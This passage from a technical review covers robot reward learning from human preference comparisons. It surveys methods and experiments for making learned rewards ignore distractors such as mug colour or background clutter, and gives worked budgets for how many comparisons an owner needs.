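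Not all of that gain can be credited to ignoring clutter. The robot failed to pick up the cup in 15% of tests with the extra input and 48% without it, and the researchers attribute its better precision to the markers, from which it learns where objects are. The other objects were also placed at random during training, so this study didn't test a distractor that was correlated with good behaviour. Eight of the ten students had interacted with robots before, and the researchers warn that people may forget a relevant object or name an irrelevant one.

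*CIVIL* models learning from demonstrations as linear regression with random errors. In that model, the number of demonstrations needed for a given prediction error grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, so removing half of the features should roughly halve the demonstrations. *CIVIL* argues that the number grows exponentially, which would make blacking out the background much more valuable, but this doesn't follow from its model.

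### Messages that name a neglected feature

People can also leave out a feature without noticing. A person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at varying distances, even though they want the robot to stay away from it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model each demonstrated motion τ as having probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

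where φᵢ is a feature's value, θᵢ is how much the person wants it and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product of β and θ affects the motion. A weight of 2 with attention 0.1 gives the same demonstrations as a weight of 0.2 with attention 1, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish neglect from indifference.

Their method, ASQ, looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person had controlled them. It estimates how much variation to expect by simulating robots that do and don't optimise each feature. The program then displays a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and the person gives more demonstrations with that feature in mind. When fitting the reward, the program uses the new demonstrations mainly for the named feature and the old ones for the rest.

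Distractors cause trouble here because they also vary widely, so mug colour looks just like a neglected feature. Merker and colleagues therefore ask a language model, GPT-5.2, which features a typical person would consider necessary, and drop the others before the search begins. This also keeps the search small, since four features have 16 possible subsets and eight have 256.

In simulation, an arm carrying a coffee cup had to learn four relevant features. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of them, then up to five more. ASQ recovered the reward better than requests about random features whenever the first demonstrations neglected one feature, and usually when they neglected two. It still matched or beat the random requests after the researchers added four distractors, which were the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen.

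The language model removed those distractors, however, and the features it kept happened to be the ones the simulated person cared about. If an owner does want the cup kept away from the fork, the program will never ask about it. The researchers suggest that the robot could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters at all. The owner could then exclude a distractor with one answer, but the researchers haven't tested this.

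Twelve people then taught a real arm under three conditions: they received no guidance, watched the robot's current behaviour, or read a message naming the neglected feature. They gave three demonstrations for each of two features in every condition. The table shows how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where the worst available motion scores 0 and the best scores 1.

| Guidance | Change in reward |
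|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
| Robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Message naming the feature | +0.021 |

The difference is statistically significant but small, at about 4% of the scale. It also depends on how the program weights the demonstrations. With equal weights, the demonstrations that followed a message gave −0.017, no better than the others. When the researchers applied the special weights in every condition, the differences were no longer significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the program having information about which feature the person was attending to, and less from better demonstrations.

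The messages didn't noticeably reduce the effort people reported, and only five of the twelve preferred them. Every message in the study named the right feature, so the result doesn't cover mistakes by the detector. The researchers had also written the features by hand as formulas. An image encoder doesn't come with named features, so a message about its 17th output would mean nothing to the owner.

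### Letting a vision-language model answer most questions

A vision-language model connects images with text, so it can compare two videos with a written description of the task. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, use a small one to answer most comparisons and save the rest for an "oracle", their term for a more reliable but expensive source of answers. Their method, ROVED, works as follows:

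1. The small model scores every frame by how similar it is to the task description. The clip with the higher total becomes the preferred one.
2. The program checks this label against the current reward. If the reward roughly agrees, it keeps the label.
3. If the reward gives the label less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, the program reverses it.
4. Labels between these limits count as uncertain, and the oracle answers some of those pairs.
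5. The oracle's answers train the reward and also two small layers added to the vision-language model, so that its later labels improve.

RAPL also used a program to produce extra rankings, but its program had learned from the owner's answers. ROVED's small model starts with no information about the owner beyond the task description.

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight simulated manipulation tasks. On most tasks, it matched PEBBLE, a standard method that sends every question to the oracle, with about half as many oracle answers. On three harder tasks, it needed 63.5% fewer answers for pressing a button, 66.6% fewer for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. Starting from a vision-language model already adapted to a related task increased the reduction to between 75% and 90%, so that in the best case 2,500 answers were as effective as 25,000.

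The paper defines the oracle as either a person or a large vision-language model. It reports no human participants and doesn't specify who answered in the main experiments, so the answers almost certainly came from a program with access to the simulator's true reward. In a separate test on a few tasks, the oracle was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old. ROVED halved the number of questions in that test from 20,000 to 10,000, which still takes about 14 hours of model time at about 5 seconds per question.

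The savings therefore show that a cheap labeler can replace many accurate answers, but they don't account for human error. The remaining 2,500 answers would also take a person almost five hours, at 7 seconds per comparison.

ROVED doesn't measure whether any part of its system ignores distractors. Only the vision-language model uses images, while the reward and the policy receive exact measurements from the simulator. If those measurements don't include mug colour, the reward can't use it directly, regardless of the labels, whereas a reward that takes images as input could.

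### Distractors that the labeler brings in

Because a vision-language model has its own pre-training, its labels can add distractors to a reward that had none. The similarity score in ROVED covers the whole image, not just the part that matters to the owner. In an invented example, the description is "carry the mug upright to the tray", an upright mug adds 0.01 to a frame's score, and a white mug adds 0.02 because captioned photographs mostly show white mugs. Over a clip of 50 frames, uprightness adds 0.5 and whiteness adds 1.0, so the model would always label a clip of a tilted white mug as better than one of an upright black mug.

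These errors are correlated with a distractor, so they don't average out. Suppose 5% of 30,000 pairs are conflict pairs for colour, and the vision-language model labels 27,500 of the 30,000 while the oracle labels the other 2,500. If both sets contain conflict pairs at the same rate, the model's labels would include about 1,375 votes for the white mug, and the oracle's would include about 125 against it.

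ROVED tries to prevent this by sending uncertain pairs to the oracle, but it counts a pair as uncertain only when the reward and the label disagree to some extent. Once the reward has also learned to favour white mugs, it agrees with the wrong label, so the program keeps that label and may even reverse a correct one. The main protection is that both models train on the first 250 oracle answers before any automatic labels arrive. At the same 5% rate, those answers include about 12 conflict pairs.

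Adapting the vision-language model helps. When Ghosh and colleagues left it fixed, success rose at first and then fell. They also train it to predict the robot's action from two successive frames, which keeps its labels useful as the robot improves. This training could help the model ignore a tablecloth, which gives no information about the action. But it could also lead the model to emphasise the arm, whose appearance is highly informative about the action. The arm was one of the main distractors in the rewards that Tian and colleagues trained directly on rankings.

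Some indirect evidence supports the concern. Ghosh and colleagues attribute noisy labels to the gap between a model's training images and the robot's scene. In *CIVIL*, features from CLIP, a vision-language model, worked poorly in simulation and in early trials on the real arm. Miao and colleagues recovered lighting and background from SigLIP, which also learned from images paired with text. None of these studies tested whether a vision-language model's preference labels follow a distractor.

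An owner can test whether the model responds to mug colour before using any automatic labels, by giving it pairs of videos that differ only in that colour. The model will nearly always pick one video, because a tie requires exactly equal totals, so the useful measure is the difference between the totals. If recolouring a mug changes the total by more than tilting it does, the labels will teach the robot about colour. ROVED's small model produces a label in under 0.009 seconds, so 59 such tests take about half a second once the edited videos exist.

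### What each method asks of people

The table compares the main experiments. Only the last row counts comparisons, so the numbers of answers aren't interchangeable.

| Kind of answer | Number used | Who answered | Was distractor exclusion measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an edited concept matters | 240 in total | 20 people | Partly, through policy success on new simulated tasks |
| Demonstration with markers and speech | About 9 in five minutes; 13 used for training | 10 people | Yes, through policy success, but in separate tasks taught by an expert |
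| Demonstration after a message naming a feature | 3 per feature | 12 people | Only in simulation, where a language model removed the distractors |
| Comparison passed on by a vision-language model | 2,500 in the best case | Probably a program; Gemini 1.5 Pro in a separate test | No |

For background clutter, the evidence is strongest for markers and speech, because the clutter no longer predicted the right action in the real-robot tests. For mug colour, the closest match is the question about edited scenes, but it was tested on simulated images, and the answers were wrong about a fifth of the time when the concept mattered. No experiment in the table measured how many comparisons are saved by naming a distractor. An owner who tells the robot to ignore colour should still run the single-change test, which would also detect a program that implements the instruction incorrectly.

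## Setting a budget for a new scene

An owner with a new scene still needs an actual number of comparisons to collect. The evidence so far suggests working it out in this order:

1. List the features that matter and everything else that might change in the scene.
2. Answer a small pilot set of comparisons and count how often each possible distractor agrees with the preferred answer.
3. Re-stage or edit videos to break that agreement wherever it is high.
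4. Calculate the size of the first batch and collect it.
5. Train the reward and run the single-change test on every distractor.
6. Add comparisons only for the distractors that fail, then test them all again.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, although experiments support several of the steps.

### The lists and the pilot

The list of relevant features needs the most care, because leaving one out can make the learned reward rely more on distractors. Tien and colleagues showed this in their feeding task by removing information about the food from the reward network's input while keeping the distance between spoon and mouth. The trained robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The network gave more weight to the distance and to a joint angle that had no effect on the true reward. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy trained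 on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food information, so the task was still possible.

The list of distractors can be long. For the mug robot, it might include the mug's colour and pattern, the tablecloth, the direction of the light and the dishes in the background. The owner can include entries they are unsure about, because going from 20 entries to 200 adds fairly few comparisons, as the calculation below shows.

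For the pilot, the owner answers perhaps 40 comparisons and notes which distractors the preferred video had more of. Wrong answers distort the count of conflict pairs. Suppose mug colour agrees with the owner's real preference in 95% of pairs and the owner gets 10% of answers wrong. Then 14% of pairs will look like conflict pairs, but about two thirds of those will be the owner's mistakes. The owner can correct most of these mistakes by rewatching the apparent conflict pairs, about six of the 40.

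A pilot of this size shows which distractors tend to follow the preference, but not how closely. If two of the 40 pairs are genuine conflict pairs, the true agreement could be from about 83% to 99.4%. With 20 such distractors and 10% label error, the elimination formula gives fewer than 100 comparisons at 83% agreement and about 2,500 at 99.4%. Changing the videos avoids this problem because the owner sets the agreement rate instead of estimating it.

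### Breaking the agreement in the mug scene

The simplest way to break the agreement is to toss a coin for each pair to decide which video gets the blue mug. Colour then agrees with the preference in half of all pairs. The owner can do the same for the tablecloth and the lighting, with a separate toss for each.

The owner can recolour an existing video and keep the original answer, because colour isn't supposed to matter. If the owner did choose a video for its blue mug, the answer is still wrong, but randomising the colours stops it from favouring blue, provided the program trains on the edited videos instead of the originals.

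Some pairs need a deliberately bad run, such as a mug carried close to the table edge. Running arbitrary motions on a real arm is unsafe without a filter, but a filter leaves only acceptable behaviour, and a reward trained on such videos can score bad behaviour too highly. *Asking Smarter Questions*, a study in which people taught an arm to carry coffee, used simulated motions for this reason. An owner without a simulator can at least stage the bad runs with an empty mug.

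The table gives budgets for the mug scene, calculated with the elimination formula and its correction for wrong answers. The calculation assumes 10% label error and a 5% chance of missing a distractor. Every distractor starts out agreeing with the preference in 95% of pairs.

| Pairs with randomised distractors | Resulting agreement | 20 distractors | 200 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 297 | 411 |
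| One in ten | 90.5% | 155 | 215 |
| Half | 72.5% | 52 | 72 |
| All | 50% | 27 | 38 |

Without randomisation, cutting the list from 200 distractors to 20 saves 114 comparisons. Using randomisation to break the agreement saves 373 comparisons with 200 distractors and 270 with 20. Even randomising one pair in ten, or about 16 of 155, nearly halves the number of comparisons needed.

The owner may not need to randomise every distractor. If only mug colour agrees with the preference in 95% of pairs and the other 19 distractors agree in 50%, the budget is 149 pairs. Randomising colour alone reduces this to 27.

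If each comparison uses two separate videos, 297 comparisons require 594 videos and 27 require 54. Tian and colleagues needed 2.4 minutes per answer on a real robot. At that rate, 297 answers would take about 12 hours and 27 would take about one hour.

### Why a trained encoder may need more

These numbers are minimums, because the formula covers only rewards that depend on a single feature. Hwang and colleagues' results show how far a trained network can fall short of the formula's ideal case. In their coloured-cube experiment, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two, so when they trained one reward on images from all four tasks, colour agreed with the preference in half of the 2,000 comparisons. The formula gives five comparisons for one distractor at that rate with error-free answers.

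The table shows how accurate the rewards were after the researchers swapped the colours.

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, 500 comparisons | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| All four tasks together, 2,000 comparisons | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| All four together, with reasons | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Combining the tasks helped a lot, which supports breaking the agreement, although the combined reward was also trained on more comparisons in total. But it was still not much better than guessing on Pick and Pull. This is probably because it also received a description of each task, so it could learn to score red higher when picking and blue higher when pushing, a rule that fits every training answer. The owner should therefore break the agreement within each task and each type of scene. An even split of mug colors overall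 isn't enough if mugs are always blue in the morning videos and red in the evening ones.

In the third row, each comparison came with the reason "the cube is larger". A language model turns this sentence into a direction in the representation. Training then pushes the part of the reward along this direction to explain the person's choice, and the rest of the reward to be equal for both videos. Not every comparison needs a reason, since giving reasons for a quarter of them raised accuracy on Pick from 60.0% to 78.3% in the version with physical measurements, which combined two tasks. However, a program supplied all the reasons, and they were always correct.

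The formula also counts a distractor as removed once it can't explain the answers by itself, even though a small remaining weight was enough to make the Reacher arm spin. And even with ten expert videos and a fairly plain scene, RAPL kept improving up to 150 rankings.

For the mug scene, a reasonable first batch is about 100 comparisons with every distractor randomised. That is nearly four times the calculated minimum for 20 distractors, and answering them takes about 12 minutes at 7 seconds each. The figure of 100 is a judgement, and the owner still has to run the single-change test to find out whether 100 is enough.

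### Adding comparisons after a failed test

If only mug colour fails, the owner should add pairs in which colour and the preference conflict. For example, if the reward favours blue, the better video in these pairs should show a red mug. At 10% label error, the calculated minimum is six such pairs, so a second batch of 20 leaves some margin. The owner should test again before adding many more than 20, or red will start to correlate with the preference.

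*Asking Smarter Questions* provides some evidence that aiming questions at the weak points saves answers. Its robot starts with ten demonstrations and uses ASQ's diagnosis to sort the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It then adjusts its starting assumptions before asking anything:

- For well-taught features, it keeps the weights learned from the demonstrations.
- For poorly taught features, it discards the learned weights and makes no assumption.
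- For distractors, it assumes weights close to zero.

Choosing questions by information gain then mostly selects questions about the poorly taught features. In two simulated scenes with four distractor objects each, the resulting rewards were 13.0% better than those from standard active selection after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten. Setting only the distractor weights close to zero also helped, but less. The researchers conclude that much of the gain came from discarding what the demonstrations had wrongly taught about relevant features.

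They then tested the method with 12 people. Starting from the corrected weights improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which feature to focus on. But in this study the robot worked from a known list of features instead of images, and the researchers gave it the correct diagnosis.

Focusing on one feature can also leave errors in how the learner weights others. In simulation, when people considered only the feature named in the message, their answers contained no information about the distractors, so a standard learner never directly corrected the false weights it had given the distractors. This is a good reason to repeat the single-change test for every distractor after each batch, including those that passed before.

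### Distractors that first appear in deployment

New features may appear after training, such as a visitor's green mug or a vase someone puts on the table. Comparisons can't show that a feature is irrelevant if it never varied in the videos, no matter how many comparisons the owner collects. The encoder's ability to ignore that feature has to come from pre-training, from someone varying it deliberately, or from a restriction on what the encoder or reward receives.

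Recent experiments on real robots show how much a new distractor can reduce performance. *Augmentron* (2026) compared policies trained only on real recordings with policies trained on the same amount of data, half of it edited video. Each figure in the table comes from 150 trials across three tasks: placing a cup and saucer, folding a towel and inserting a vase.

| Test scene | Real recordings only | Half edited video |
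|---|---|---|
| Like the training scenes | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| New distractors | 18.0% | 45.3% |
| Changed workspace | 50.7% | 67.3% |

New distractors reduced the first group of policies' success by nearly three quarters and the second group's by about two fifths. Variation in the training data therefore made the loss considerably smaller but didn't eliminate it.

In *RoboAug* (2026), the success rate of GenAug, another method that edits training images, fell from 80% to 55% as the number of new objects rose from 0 to 10. RoboAug, which also trains the policy to tell the relevant region of the image apart from the rest, still succeeded 90% of the time with ten new objects. The researchers separately tested 170 backgrounds that the robot had never seen.

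The drop in performance also depends on the task. *WARPED* (2026), which trains robots on videos recorded from a person's viewpoint, added new background objects to five tasks. The objects made almost no difference to putting a can on a plate or taking a bottle from a rack, and caused small drops in two other tasks. The largest drop was in pouring from a mug, mostly because the robot missed its grasp. An encoder that copes with new background objects in one task may therefore not cope with them in another.

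Image editing makes it easier to vary scene features deliberately. *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (2025) adds distractors directly to real demonstration images. *World-Gymnast* starts 10% of its training episodes from edited images and the rest from the originals, but 10% is too little for a small batch of comparisons. If the tablecloth is random in one pair in ten and constant in the others, only 5% of pairs contradict the rule "more checks are better". As in the earlier case of 95% agreement, 20 distractors then require 297 comparisons. Varying the cloth in every pair reduces that to 27.

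*World-Gymnast* also keeps some edited images out of training and uses them for testing. An owner can do the same by reserving two mugs and a tablecloth for the single-change test. This gives some evidence of how well the reward works on colours and patterns it wasn't trained on, which a test on the training mugs can't provide.

### Restricting what the reward can use

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses the third option. A language model compares good demonstrations with other behaviour and describes what the person seems to want, for example to keep liquids away from electronics. When a new object appears, the model checks whether it plays the same role as an object from training. If it does, the reward treats the new object as the training object; otherwise, the model labels it a distractor. The reward doesn't change, so the person doesn't have to give more feedback.

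The researchers tested GIFT on four simulated tasks, using a pool of more than 50 objects, some of which they kept out of training. They compared it with methods that match new objects to old ones by appearance, by name, or with a language model that hadn't been told what the person wanted. GIFT predicted which of two motions a simulated person would prefer about 7% better than the next-best method in two tasks, including placing a mug, and 20% better in the other two, which were harder.

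The appearance-based method's errors show why pre-training isn't enough by itself. The method used the visual encoder DINO, which represented a broomstick as similar to a paintbrush. For a robot packing art supplies, the broomstick is a distractor, but a reward based on this similarity would treat it as relevant. GIFT avoids many such errors, but it requires a written description of every object, and a wrong description could remove something the owner cares about.

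*Robometer* (2026) instead trains one large reward model on comparisons from many robot videos. The paper argues that smaller models trained for one task tend to overfit to the visual details of their scenes. A general model may therefore be a better starting point, but an owner should still test it with the mugs and tablecloths in the new scene.

Penalising the robot for entering unfamiliar situations seems less promising. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to recognise situations unlike those in the training data and subtracted a penalty for them from the learned reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped, and the robot behaved even worse, apparently because it learned to exploit errors in the penalty as well.

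None of these studies tested whether more preference feedback helps against distractors that first appear in deployment. The closest test of a preference-trained encoder is RAPL's transfer from one robot arm to another, but it used only one budget, 150 rankings. These results give no evidence that 300 comparisons would help a robot ignore a new distractor better than 100 would.

### When more comparisons will not help

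An owner should stop adding comparisons of the same kind if the learning curve is flat and the single-change test still fails. To check whether more would help, the owner can measure how much recolouring a mug changes the reward, as a share of the gap between good and bad runs, then double the number of comparisons and measure again. If the colour effect came from coincidences in the comparisons, it should typically shrink by about 30%, because such errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If it stays the same, more comparisons of the same kind probably won't fix it.

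Hwang and colleagues measured a nearly flat curve of this kind. The table shows accuracy on Pick after the colour swap for rewards trained on physical measurements from two tasks.

| Comparisons per task | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57.3% | 73.3% |
| 500 | 62.7% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 69.3% | 91.3% |

Two hundred comparisons with reasons did better than 2,000 without them. If adding comparisons isn't improving results, the owner should therefore change the kind of feedback or the videos before paying for more answers.

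Sometimes a distractor accompanies the preference in every available video. If the arm has only carried mugs upright when moving slowly, no choice of pairs can show whether the owner wants upright mugs or slow movement. Before buying another batch, the owner should look for a conflict pair, in which the mug is upright in the faster video, and try to record one if there is none. If the robot can't move fast while keeping the mug upright, the owner can still tell the program that speed doesn't matter or edit the speed of the videos. Leaving the problem alone is risky because the robot may separate speed and tilt once it starts practising, even if they always go together in the recordings.

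Labelers may also disagree on whether a feature matters. Suppose the owner doesn't care about colour, but a flatmate wants blue mugs moved first. If each answers half the comparisons, about half of the answers to conflict pairs will favour blue. This amounts to a 50% error rate on those pairs, at which no number of comparisons is enough. With two people who ignore colour and one who follows it, enough comparisons will still produce a reward that matches the majority's preference, but it won't reflect the third person's. If every distractor is random and each person errs 10% of the time by their own standard, the calculated number of comparisons for 20 distractors rises from 27 to 164.

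The owner can tell disagreement from ordinary mistakes by showing each labeler the same motion with mugs of different colours. A labeler who keeps choosing blue is showing a preference, not making random errors. If the labelers disagree about colour, they have to decide together whether it belongs in the reward, or the owner can train a separate reward for each of them.
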